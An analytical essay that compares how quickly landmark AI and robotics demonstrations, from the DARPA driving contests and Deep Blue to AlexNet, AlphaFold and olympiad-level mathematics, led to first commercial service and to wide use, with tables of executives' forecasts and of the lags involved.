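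Cost is also part of the performance gap. Waymo's cars drove almost 48% of their California miles without a passenger between July and September, up from 41% in the previous quarter. Remote staff helped a car about four times per hundred rides. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion that quarter on revenue of $372 million, as Hong (2026) reported in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*. The division also has other businesses, so the loss isn't all Waymo's, and some of the spending is for future growth.

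### How far is wide use?

Waymo doesn't publish its market share, but a rough estimate is about 1% of American ride-hailing trips. Its competitor Lyft gave 828 million rides in 2024 and probably had 25% to 30% of the American market, which implies a total of 53 to 64 million trips a week. Waymo gives 500,000 to 700,000 a week.

Its share of all driving is far smaller, at roughly one mile in 10,000. Waymo's cars were covering 6 million driverless miles a week by late November, according to FutureSearch, while Americans drive about 63 billion. All driving is the fairer market to measure, because people in 2007 and the years after expected the technology to change driving in general. Robotaxis are not yet widely used by either measure, so they are a censored case with a lag of more than 19 years from the Urban Challenge.

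Waymo plans to grow from about 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). At 125 rides per car per week, about the present rate, 20,000 cars would provide 2.5 million rides a week, or around 4% of American ride-hailing. Waymo could therefore meet its target and still be well short of 10%. It is also already behind schedule. Its interim goal was 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*), but its recall notices in late November covered only 4,488.

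National averages understate how far deployment has gone in a few cities. Waymo now operates in 15 cities, and in October it opened its service to anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, according to its *From the road* (2026). Ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived there, according to an analysis covered in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026), though other factors may have contributed. An accurate forecast for robotaxis in central San Francisco or Los Angeles would have needed a much earlier date than one for the United States as a whole.

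Most of Waymo's American rivals have done worse. In 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit. California withdrew Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the service a year later, after spending more than $10 billion. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, 36 companies hold permits to test self-driving cars with a driver on board, down from a peak of 58. Tesla and Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, have started carrying passengers, but the Miami Herald reported that both operated on a much smaller scale than Waymo.

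Chinese companies have been more successful. In August 2022 Baidu won permission to charge for rides in Wuhan and Chongqing with no staff in the car. That was less than two years after Waymo opened its service in Phoenix, whereas SpaceX's first rival took almost ten years to match its booster landing. By October 2025 Baidu's service had reached 250,000 driverless rides in a week, the level Waymo had reported six months earlier.

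### What executives forecast

Between 2012 and 2017, senior people at technology and car companies made many public predictions about self-driving cars. The table lists some of the best known.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast or goal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google | September 2012 | ordinary people able to experience self-driving cars within five years | rides with a safety driver in 2017, without one in 2020 |
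| Carlos Ghosn, Nissan | August 2013 | several affordable self-driving models on sale by 2020 | none on sale by 2020 |
| Chris Urmson, Google | March 2015 | his son, then 11, would not need a driving licence at 16 | driverless rides open to the public only in part of Phoenix by 2020 |
| Mark Fields, Ford | August 2016 | large numbers of ride-hailing cars without steering wheels by 2021 | Ford's self-driving partner, Argo AI, closed in 2022 |
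| John Zimmer, Lyft | September 2016 | most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | a negligible share by 2021 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | October 2016 | a Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | no such drive by that date |
| Dan Ammann, General Motors | November 2017 | robotaxi service in dense cities in 2019 | Cruise opened driverless rides to the public in 2022 |

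The forecasts of first service were much more accurate than the forecasts of wide use. Brin's forecast was right if rides with a safety driver count, and three years too early if they don't. Ammann's was also about three years too early. Zimmer's date passed five years ago, and driverless cars still provide only about 1% of American ride-hailing trips. The executives seem to have judged fairly well when engineers could get a service running in one favourable place, but to have greatly underestimated how long it would take to spread.

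People may remember these famous predictions partly because they were wrong. The executives also had investors and recruits to attract. More cautious specialists were easy to find at the time. Gill Pratt, the head of Toyota's research institute, said in January 2017 that nobody in the car or computer industries was close to a car that could drive itself everywhere. Like Pomerleau, he had spent years working on robots outside the laboratory.

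### Did the contests speed up deployment?

The best evidence that the contests spurred development is the contrast with the drives of 1995. Those covered far greater distances, on public roads, but most of the funding was gone within a few years. After the 2007 contest, a rich company hired the leaders of the top two teams and began work almost at once. Carnegie Mellon University also credits the contests with persuading carmakers to put the intelligence in the car instead of rebuilding the roads.

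The contests also led to a spinning laser scanner that measured distances in every direction many times a second. David Hall, whose truck was among the 15 finalists of 2004, built it after that contest. Most of the finishers in 2007 used it, and so did Google's early cars. Hall's company made loudspeakers and would have had little reason to develop the scanner without the contests.

On the other hand, the contestants drew on two decades of earlier research, and computers and cameras would have kept getting cheaper anyway. The Japanese manufacturer Komatsu also put driverless trucks into commercial service at a Chilean copper mine in 2008, after its own long development programme. A mine has a single owner who can keep other people out of the way, so these trucks had much less to deal with than a taxi does. Progress in image recognition after 2012, which had nothing to do with DARPA, helped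 every self-driving car company.

The contests probably brought driverless taxis forward by a few years, mainly by gathering people who then worked together at Google. Nobody can measure this precisely, because no comparable country went without them. The contests did much less for their original purpose, which was to help the US military make a third of its ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. The military fell far short of that target.

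A contest can speed up a technology without making it much easier to forecast when the technology will arrive. The 2007 results were a good reason to expect a serious commercial project soon, but they were as consistent with a first service in 2012 as with one in 2020, because they contained no information about pedestrians, running costs or how often a car would need help.

### The robots of 2015

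Pratt had earlier run a fourth contest for DARPA, the Robotics Challenge. It was a response to the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima, Japan, where radiation kept workers away from equipment that might have limited the damage. DARPA wanted robots that could work in places and use tools designed for people.

At the June 2015 final in Pomona, California, 23 teams each had an hour to complete eight tasks. The robot had to drive a small vehicle, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, perform a surprise task, cross rubble and climb stairs. Operators guided the robots remotely over a radio link that DARPA deliberately interrupted, so the robots had to do some things without help.

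Three teams completed all eight tasks, but the robots were visibly slower and less reliable than people. The winner, from the South Korean university KAIST, took 44 minutes and 28 seconds for work that a healthy person could do in a few minutes. Its robot could kneel and roll on wheels in its knees, which avoided much of the risk of walking. Many of the others fell over, some while opening the door or stepping out of the vehicle, and videos of the falls became more famous than the winning run.

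Humanoid robots have still not entered regular service in disaster work, the task tested in the contest, more than 11 years later. At Fukushima, the plant's owner has relied on other designs, including tracked and four-legged robots.

Paid work for humanoids began in June 2024, when the logistics company GXO started paying for Digit, a two-legged robot made by Agility Robotics, to move plastic tubs onto a conveyor at a warehouse in Georgia. This was nine years after the final in Pomona, and the work was still much easier than the course there, because the robot repeated a single task on a flat floor. The startup Figure had a robot load metal parts at a BMW factory for 11 months and reported in late 2025 that the robot had handled more than 90,000 of them.

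Some people from the robot contest moved into industry, as some had after the driving contests. The founders of Apptronik, a Texas company that makes humanoids for factories, had worked on a NASA robot for an earlier round of the Robotics Challenge. At least one home robot still relies on a remote operator, as the robots in Pomona did.

The research firm Omdia estimated that makers shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025, many of them to laboratories, schools and shows rather than paying factories. Even if makers shipped ten times as many to factories in 2026, those humanoids would equal only about 3% of the 4.7 million industrial robots already at work.

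## Did victories over human game champions lead to useful AI?

DARPA's contests tested simplified versions of jobs that people already wanted machines to do. A win at chess, Go or a television quiz is further from practical use. It can still lead to something useful if cheap computers can soon play as well, if the winning company builds a product, or if engineers apply the method to other tasks. These outcomes can come years apart, and one can happen without the others.

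### Deep Blue and chess

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. Forty years earlier Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, had predicted that a computer would become champion within ten years.

Deep Blue won mainly by examining about 200 million positions a second. It followed possible moves and replies to a certain depth and scored each final position for features such as the safety of the king. It then worked backwards, assuming that each side would pick its best move, and skipped lines of play that could not change its choice. Most of its computing power came from 480 custom chips, as Hsu explained in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* (1999). The chips generated chess moves and scored positions directly in their circuits, and grandmasters helped IBM's team adjust the scoring.

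Desktop computers reached Deep Blue's level about nine years after it beat Garry Kasparov. In 2006 the commercial program Deep Fritz beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik by four points to two on a PC. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* reports that the best program's rating also passed the best human's on a Swedish list that year. It adds that winning one match did not prove Deep Blue stronger than Kasparov overall. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, a program on a mobile phone, scored 9½ out of 10 at a tournament in Buenos Aires. Its opponents were much weaker than Kasparov, but better software let it win while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second, less than a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate.

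Chess programs improved steadily throughout this period. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* used ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against each other on standard computers. Between 1984 and 2018, the best rating never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress. The most notable jump, of four years, came in 2008, when the association introduced faster computers and a strong new program at about the same time. Deep Blue ran on special hardware and is not on the list, so the ratings can't show whether it was a leap. But they suggest that a forecaster could have estimated from the trend, without Deep Blue's match, when desktop programs would reach champion strength.

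Companies had been selling chess computers since the 1970s, but IBM retired Deep Blue instead of selling it. IBM hoped to use the same kind of parallel computing for drug design and financial modelling, but the general-purpose computers that housed the chess chips were already on sale. The chips worked only for chess, so an engineer with a different problem would have needed new chips and a new scoring formula. Only the look-ahead search could have been reused, and AI researchers had used that since the 1950s. No well-known service outside chess uses Deep Blue's method, so Deep Blue remains a censored case after more than 29 years.

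### Watson and medicine

In February 2011 IBM's program Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the most successful contestants, on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* Watson analysed the wording of a clue to work out what sort of answer it needed, such as a person or a city. It then searched about 200 million stored pages and often found hundreds of possible answers. More than 100 scoring programs checked each one, for instance by testing whether the dates fitted. A statistical model trained on old clues with known answers combined the scores into a probability that the answer was right. Watson pressed the buzzer only if the probability for its best answer was high enough.

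The method had odd failures. In one final round, where every contestant has to answer, the category was US cities, but Watson answered "Toronto". Watson treated the category as only one piece of evidence among many.

IBM chose medicine as an early market. In the week of the broadcast, it announced a partnership with the speech-recognition company Nuance and said it expected the first products within 18 to 24 months. It nominally met this forecast in February 2013, when it announced commercial products for a health insurer and cancer clinics.

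The best-known project was at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. In October 2013, The Texas Tribune reported that MD Anderson and IBM were developing a program, the Oncology Expert Adviser, to interpret patients' records and the medical literature and help doctors choose treatments. The project, called APOLLO, was part of the hospital's Moon Shots Program, which aimed to dramatically reduce deaths from eight types of cancer.

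MD Anderson spent about $62 million on its Watson system. Almost $40 million went to IBM and over $21 million to the consultancy PwC, nearly all without board approval, according to the technology magazine CIO. *IBM Watson Lost MD Anderson, but Has Plenty of Momentum* quotes the university's auditors, who found that in September 2016 doctors were not using the system to treat patients and nobody had piloted it outside MD Anderson.

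The audit is weaker evidence against the software than the project's cost suggests. Becker's Hospital Review's *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold* reports that the auditors examined how the project was managed, not how well the system worked, and that IBM called the pilot a success. The hospital had also switched to a new electronic record system that the program could not use. Poor management or a change of record system can keep a working program from reaching patients, and winning a quiz show does not test whether a program will face either problem.

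Other hospitals did buy a Watson product. Best Practice AI quotes a 2017 report by the health news site STAT that more than 50 hospitals on five continents had agreements to use Watson for Oncology, which IBM had developed with another American cancer centre. The lag to first service was therefore probably six years at most, but 50 hospitals are far below a tenth of the market. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell the data and analytics business of its Watson Health division to the investment firm Francisco Partners, for over $1 billion according to press reports. IBM had spent about $4 billion buying health-data companies, and much of what it sold had come from them, so the price is a poor measure of what the quiz technology was worth.

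The quiz was also an easier problem than cancer treatment. Each clue had one agreed answer, usually a name or title that appeared in Watson's stored pages, and IBM had thousands of old clues for training. Watson usually didn't have to answer when its confidence score was low. A cancer patient's notes may have gaps, specialists may disagree about the best treatment, and it may take years to learn whether the treatment worked.

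From late 2022, almost twelve years after the broadcast, anyone could put quiz questions to a free chatbot that used a large language model and none of Watson's scoring programs. Many chatbots now search for documents before they answer, as Watson did, but researchers had built systems that did this before Watson, so the similarity is not good evidence that chatbots got the method from Watson.

### How AlphaGo chose its moves

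Go offers about 250 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, so no computer can search every possibility. Programmers had also failed to write a good formula for scoring positions. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind's program learned to judge both moves and positions.

One neural network, the policy network, estimated how likely an expert was to play each move. The researchers trained it on 30 million positions from an online Go server, and it predicted the expert's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier program. They then had a copy play against other versions of itself and strengthened the choices that led to wins. A second network, the value network, learned from these games to estimate who would win from a given position. At first it memorised game results,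 and its error was about twice as high on new games as on the training games. Training it on 30 million positions, each from a different game, almost removed this difference.

During play, AlphaGo combined the networks with a tree search. At each step down the tree, it picked the move with the highest sum of two numbers. One was the average result of earlier tries, and the other was a bonus proportional to

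P / (1 + N)

where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. A move with a probability of 0.4 starts with a bonus proportional to 0.4, which falls to 0.1 after three tries, so the search moves on to other moves unless the results are good. At the end of each line, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game. It finally played the move it had tried most often.

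Experts have made large errors in both directions even in predicting when machines would win the games themselves. Simon's prediction for chess was 30 years too early. In Go, AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none in October 2015, five months before the match against Lee Sedol. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest earlier programs, had guessed in 2014 that a machine might need another ten years. In Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*, David Fotland, who had written another Go program, called the leap "completely unexpected". Deep Blue's chief engineer, Feng-hsiung Hsu, had estimated in 2007 that it would take about ten years, which was nearly right, although he expected the machine to win by brute-force search.

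Champion-level play became possible on modest hardware much faster in Go than in chess. The main multi-machine version of AlphaGo that Silver and colleagues described used 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors. In May 2018, about two years after the match against Lee, Facebook released a free program, ELF OpenGo, that had won all 14 of its games against four leading professionals while running on a single graphics processor. Training it had taken about 2,000 graphics processors, but users did not have to repeat the training.

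### Where AlphaGo's method went next

Silver and Hassabis (2016) announced the program in *AlphaGo*, where they hoped that its general-purpose methods would one day help with problems such as modelling the climate and analysing disease. Ten years later, Hassabis (2026) wrote in *From games to biology and beyond* that the victory signalled that the techniques for tackling real scientific problems had become available. Hassabis runs DeepMind and has an obvious interest in this account, but part of it is easy to check because DeepMind's technical papers describe which later systems reused the method.

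| System | Year | What it took from AlphaGo's line | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 2017 | networks, self-play and tree search, without human games | champion-level chess, shogi and Go |
| MuZero | 2019 | AlphaZero's method, with a learned model of the rules | better compression of some YouTube videos from 2022 |
| AlphaTensor | 2022 | AlphaZero's method | new ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) |
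| AlphaDev | 2023 | AlphaZero's method | faster sorting routines in a standard programming library |
| AlphaProof | 2024 | AlphaZero's learning method, with a language model | computer-checked solutions to olympiad problems |

AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go from their rules alone. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second, while its opponent Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, examined 70 million. AlphaZero won 28 of their 100 games and drew the rest. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it the first program to show that a game-playing method could be both general and strong. AlphaZero also slightly outperformed its Go-only predecessor without using the symmetry of the Go board, so making the method more general did not weaken it.

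DeepMind's researchers applied the method elsewhere by turning practical problems into games. In AlphaTensor's game, each move added one multiplication to a procedure for multiplying two matrices, and the goal was to complete a correct procedure in as few moves as possible. For four-by-four matrices in arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1, it found a procedure with 47 multiplications, two fewer than the previous best. AlphaDev built short sorting programs one machine instruction at a time and scored them for correctness and speed. Its routines were up to 70% faster on very short lists, but less than 2% faster on lists of more than 250,000 items.

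The sorting routines are the clearest case of first service. By 2023, no more than about seven years after the match against Lee, they were part of an open-source library that programmers outside DeepMind use. The YouTube work came slightly earlier, but YouTube and DeepMind belong to the same company. The method is still not widely used for climate or disease, the areas Silver and Hassabis had mentioned, after more than ten years.

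Several other AI successes are less closely connected to the game victories. In July 2016 DeepMind announced that neural networks had cut the energy used for cooling in Google's data centres by up to 40%, but this system did not use AlphaGo's self-play or tree search. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, learned from structures that biologists had already measured, and much of the AI work in mathematics since 2025 relies on language models. AlphaGo may have helped indirectly by attracting money and talented people or by making researchers more confident, but nobody can say how much later these successes would have come without it.

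### Poker and video games

Poker programs had to play without seeing their opponents' cards. In January 2017 Carnegie Mellon University's program Libratus beat four professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player poker. Its successor Pluribus beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019, and its training would have cost only about $150 on rented computers. Tuomas Sandholm, who led the work, founded companies to apply the methods to business and defence, and one of them won a US military contract worth up to $10 million. The contract is evidence that people tried to apply the methods outside poker, but not that the methods came into regular use.

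OpenAI's program for the team video game Dota 2 beat the reigning world champions in April 2019, with a restricted choice of characters. OpenAI used the same learning algorithm and much of the same code to train a robot hand to turn a block, but closed its robotics team about two years later. The algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, had more success in training language models to follow instructions, including the models behind the first version of ChatGPT. This reuse is well documented, but OpenAI published the algorithm in 2017, before the Dota victory, so the match mainly showed how well the algorithm worked on a very large scale.

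In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players of the strategy game StarCraft II, but it did not defeat a reigning world champion. No widely used product has come from it.

### Was each victory a first step?

People often describe a machine's success at a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, found such descriptions of Deep Blue, OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and Watson, which IBM called "a first step into cognitive systems". The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called this reasoning the first-step fallacy. The engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon.

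In a talk quoted by Dreyfus (1972) in *What Computers Can't Do*, Bar-Hillel said that getting a computer to do something a little is a much smaller step than getting it to do it well. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, Stuart's brother, thought this too generous, because the first step might not be in the right direction. He argued that researchers should call something a first step only if they have reason to believe that more steps of the same kind would reach the goal. His examples included a language program that contained definitions of only 50 to 60 words. Its author, Ross Quillian, had hoped it could use known words to learn new ones, but concluded after two years that the task was much too difficult.

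The history of chess supports Bar-Hillel. In 1951 Alan Turing published a program that could play a full game, but a computer didn't beat the world champion until 46 years later. A machine that beats a champion already plays well, though, so its practical use depends on whether its method works on other problems. Deep Blue's method did not, and adding more chips of the same kind would only have improved its chess, as Dreyfus's argument implies.

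The usual reply is that general learning methods are different, because researchers can train them on a new task without writing new rules by hand. AlphaGo supports this reply, since its networks were of a type already used to recognise images, and DeepMind reused the method behind AlphaGo's successor for sorting, matrix multiplication and proofs. Dreyfus's book was mostly about programs that followed hand-written rules, which it explicitly distinguished from simulated networks of neurons, so AlphaGo's success does not refute his criticism of those programs.

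Learning alone was not enough, though. Watson also learned from examples how to weigh evidence, but it did not become widely used in medicine. AlphaGo's method worked best on problems that resembled Go in two ways: a computer could work out exactly what each move did, and it could score the result automatically, millions of times, with little effort. Sorting programs and computer-checked proofs meet both conditions, but treating a cancer patient meets neither.

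Forecasters in March 2016 also had evidence other than AlphaGo for general learning methods. Millions of people already used products in which neural networks recognised speech on phones and sorted photographs. AlphaGo's match showed something new, that similar networks could guide a search through a very large number of possibilities, but the products were better evidence that the networks could handle ordinary, untidy data.

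## Which other AI demonstrations led quickly to use, and which did not?

In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet won a competition for recognising objects in pictures, and by 2016 millions of people were using photo-sorting products that grew out of that result. Machine translation was first demonstrated publicly in 1954 and took about sixty years to come into wide use. The table gives the lags for these two demonstrations and four others.

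| Demonstration | Forecast at the time | Lag to first service | Lag to wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgetown-IBM translation, January 1954 | translation in important fields within three to five years | about 10 years, with human editors | about 60 years |
| AlexNet, October 2012 | machines that see, drive and work in factories, no date | 7 months, in photo search | under 5 years, in photo search |
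| CheXNet reading chest X-rays, November 2017 | AI better than radiologists by 2021, or 2026 at the latest | about 2 years, as an aid | at most 7 years, as an aid |
| GPT-3 writing text, May 2020 | "a very early glimpse", no date | under 6 months | about 3 years |
| AlphaFold 2 predicting protein shapes, November 2020 | a change in medicine and research, no date | 8 months, in research | under 2 years, in research |
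| Gold-medal scores at the mathematical olympiad, July 2025 | tools for mathematicians, no date | about 2 weeks | at most 16 months |

Only the forecasts for translation and X-rays included dates, and both were too optimistic. But people may remember these forecasts, like those for self-driving cars, partly because they were wrong.

### Photographs and chest X-rays

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto trained AlexNet on 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. Each program in the contest could make five guesses per picture, and all five of AlexNet's were wrong for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. Training took about six days on two graphics cards made for video games. The Toronto researchers predicted only that faster cards and more data would improve the results. John Markoff of the New York Times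 wrote that November that programs of this kind could lead to machines that converse, drive cars and work in factories.

Google bought the researchers' company in March 2013 and added a similar network to its photo search in May, seven months after the contest. People could now search for "sunset" in pictures they had never labelled. Google Photos, which opened in 2015 with the same kind of search, had 500 million monthly users by May 2017, roughly a sixth of the world's smartphone owners. Photo search therefore came into wide use less than five years after the contest. Driverless cars, which Markoff also mentioned, are not yet widely used.

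In 2016 Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (2026), Hinton thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most.

A year later a Stanford University team seemed to have proved him right. *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) reported that the team's program detected pneumonia in chest X-rays better than practising radiologists. The program belonged to the same family of networks as AlexNet. The team started with the settings of a network that had already learned from the ImageNet photographs, then trained it on X-rays.

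The test compared CheXNet with four radiologists on 420 X-rays. Each reader received an F1 score, which combines the share of flagged X-rays that really show pneumonia with the share of pneumonia X-rays that the reader flags. A perfect score is 1. The team had no independent diagnosis, such as a laboratory test, so it graded CheXNet and each radiologist against the other four readers. CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387, but the best radiologist scored 0.442. All these scores are low because the readers often disagreed. The test also left out patients' histories and side-view X-rays. Doctors need side views for up to 15% of accurate diagnoses.

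Within about two years, regulators began to clear similar programs to help doctors read chest X-rays, and AI is now common in radiology departments. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* cites a 2024 estimate that 48% of radiologists used AI in some way. The Royal College of Radiologists reports in *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR* that 75% of British radiology departments used it in 2025, up from 69% a year earlier. Antonopoulos describes a network of 20 centres where 91% of radiologists had used AI tools and reports on injury X-rays were ready 33% sooner.

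AI in radiology came into wide use fairly quickly. It looks slow because Hinton had forecast that it would replace doctors, but the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years. US training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025. The software company Synthesis Health gives a figure of 1,241 for the following year in *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026). The Royal College found that AI was not yet reducing workloads overall, and that Britain was short of 2,300 radiologists.

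Hinton explained in 2025 that he had meant only the analysis of images. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images, so even perfect image analysis would leave them much of their job. Many radiologists now work from home and spend far more of their day on scans, so that figure may understate how much of their work AI could do.

The networks also had a harder task in hospitals than in photo search. Mousa reports that a program's accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital it was not trained on, partly because hospitals use different equipment. One radiologist described a program that mistook surgical staples for bleeding. Most programs detect only one condition in one type of scan, so a hospital would need dozens to cover an ordinary day's work.

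### Two demonstrations with language

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences in Latin letters, and an IBM 701 computer printed English translations almost at once. Plumb (1954) reported the demonstration on the front page of the New York Times, in *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, and quoted one of the translations: "We transmit thoughts by means of speech."

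Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, explains how the program worked. Linguists at Georgetown University gave it a dictionary of 250 word stems and endings, each with at most two English translations and a set of numerical codes. Six rules used the codes to choose between translations and order the words. For example, the Russian words for "angle" and "coal" can share the stem *ugl-*, so the program checked the ending and printed "angle" for *-a* and "coal" for *-ya*. Another rule swapped two words if their codes matched, which turned *gyeneral mayor* into "major general".

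The rules could use only neighbouring items, and the linguists had chosen the 60 or so sentences to suit the rules. Most were about chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as "Starch is produced out of potatoes." Reporters mostly quoted the 20 or so others, which covered law, politics and other subjects, and the linguists had written codes specially for them. None of the sentences was a question or contained "not".

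Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, forecast that in "five, perhaps three, years" machines might well be translating texts in important fields in several languages. Plumb reported a narrower forecast, that IBM expected to have a special translating machine ready in three to five years and the linguists thought they could finish their part by then. Newspaper readers could tell from the vocabulary size he gave that the experiment was small, but not that much of the program worked only for the sentences demonstrated.

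The Georgetown group received no grant for further work until June 1956, and after a few months of study it abandoned the 1954 coding. When the group tried to produce useful translations in 1962, people had to correct them, and the corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation. Ten years after the demonstration, the US government asked ALPAC, a committee of scientists and linguists, whether machine translation deserved more money. *Language and Machines* (1966), the committee's report, concluded that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text without human editing, and that there was no immediate prospect of it.

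The committee printed sentences from 1954 beside recent machine output and observed that the old ones were easier to read. Hutchins considers the comparison unfair, because the 1954 program had to handle only sentences its makers had picked. But that selection also misled people, because it removed the hard part of the problem and they could not tell this from the fluent English. Nelson (1967) reported in Science that only a small number of American institutions still had translation projects by early 1967.

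The US Air Force was using machine translation, with human editors, by 1964, so about ten years passed between the demonstration and first service. The public waited much longer. *Online and Free! Ten Years of Online Machine Translation* (Gaspari and Hutchins, 2007) dates the first online service to 1988, when subscribers to the French Minitel network could have a page translated for about $1.20. The first free service on the web, Babel Fish, opened on 9 December 1997 and was handling 500,000 translations a day by the following May.

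Google Translate followed in 2006. By November 2015, Google counted more than 300 million installations of its Android app, equal to about a tenth of the world's internet users, so wide use came about sixty years after the 1954 demonstration. That date is approximate because some people installed the app without using it and others used the website. In 1954 people expected machines to translate technical literature for scientists, but the most common request today is "Thank you", according to *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* (Yao, 2026). Google now translates about a trillion words a month, with neural networks that use none of the 1954 rules.

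GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020, had learned to continue any text by predicting the next word, so a user who typed a few examples of a task could often get it to complete another example. In one of OpenAI's tests, people correctly judged whether short news articles were written by GPT-3 or by a human only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. But GPT-3 also invented facts and made elementary mistakes. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that July that the hype was "way too much" and called the model a very early glimpse of what was coming.

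Developers outside OpenAI could apply to try GPT-3 from June 2020, and OpenAI started charging them in October. By March 2021 more than 300 applications used it. The general public took little notice until 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot built on a successor to GPT-3. It had a million users within five days and, by one estimate, 100 million monthly users by January. The Pew Research Center found that 18% of American adults had used it by July 2023. Wide use came about three years after GPT-3 and eight months after ChatGPT.

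Between the two releases, OpenAI trained its models to follow instructions, using human-written answers and human rankings of the models' answers. In tests published in early 2022, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, even when the new model was more than a hundred times smaller. OpenAI could make GPT-3 much more useful by training it further, while the Georgetown researchers had to discard their program and start again.

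Access also made a difference. In GPT-3's first months, thousands of outsiders typed in their own requests and published the failures along with the successes. The Georgetown-IBM translation program had a vocabulary of only 250 stems and endings, so outsiders couldn't test it this way and had to rely on the sentences its makers chose.

### Proteins and proofs

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 went into use almost as quickly as AlexNet. Proteins are chains of small molecules folded into complicated shapes, which largely determine what the proteins do. Measuring a protein's shape in the laboratory can take months or years. Every two years, researchers compete to predict shapes that others have measured but not yet published. In November 2020 AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers regarded about 90 as comparable with a laboratory measurement. Andrei Lupas, a biologist who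 helped assess the entries, told the journal Nature that AlphaFold 2 would change medicine, research and "everything".

DeepMind released AlphaFold's code in July 2021 and, a week later, a free database of about 350,000 predicted structures. A year after that, the database held more than 200 million structures, covering nearly every known protein, and over 500,000 researchers had used it. The world has about nine million researchers in all fields, so more than a tenth of biologists had almost certainly used it. Wide use in research therefore came less than two years after the demonstration.

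Medicine is taking much longer. Regulators have not yet approved a drug that began with an AlphaFold prediction. Isomorphic Labs, which DeepMind's owner founded in 2021 to design drugs with AI, hoped to start its first clinical trials by the end of 2025 and then moved the date to the end of 2026. Trials usually take six years or more, so approval before the early 2030s would be surprising.

Regulation is only part of the reason AlphaFold has not led quickly to new drugs. Knowing a protein's shape helps chemists find a molecule that will attach to it, but does little to ensure that the molecule is safe or helps patients enough. Those two problems cause most of the failures in clinical trials, where about nine in ten drugs fail. A twelve-year drug project would also still take ten years even if AlphaFold saved two.

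Progress in mathematics has been faster still. In July 2025 AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, within the normal time limits. Each scored 35 points out of 42, just enough for a gold medal, which about a tenth of the human contestants won. DeepMind expected such systems to become invaluable tools for mathematicians but gave no date. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London was more doubtful, recalling that when he arrived at university with his own gold medal, he could not have helped research mathematicians.

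Buzzard had good reason to be cautious, because olympiad problems have known solutions that a talented teenager can find in a few hours. But AI went from olympiad problems to a research result in only ten months. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Paul Erdős had conjectured in 1946 that, for points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than the number of points. The model found arrangements in which it grows faster than he thought possible. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, 2026).

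That October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is impractically hard. Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof came with a version a computer could check. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 claim about the distribution of prime numbers. The same month, OpenAI released a proof that the fastest way to multiply two very large *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*^2.25 arithmetic steps.

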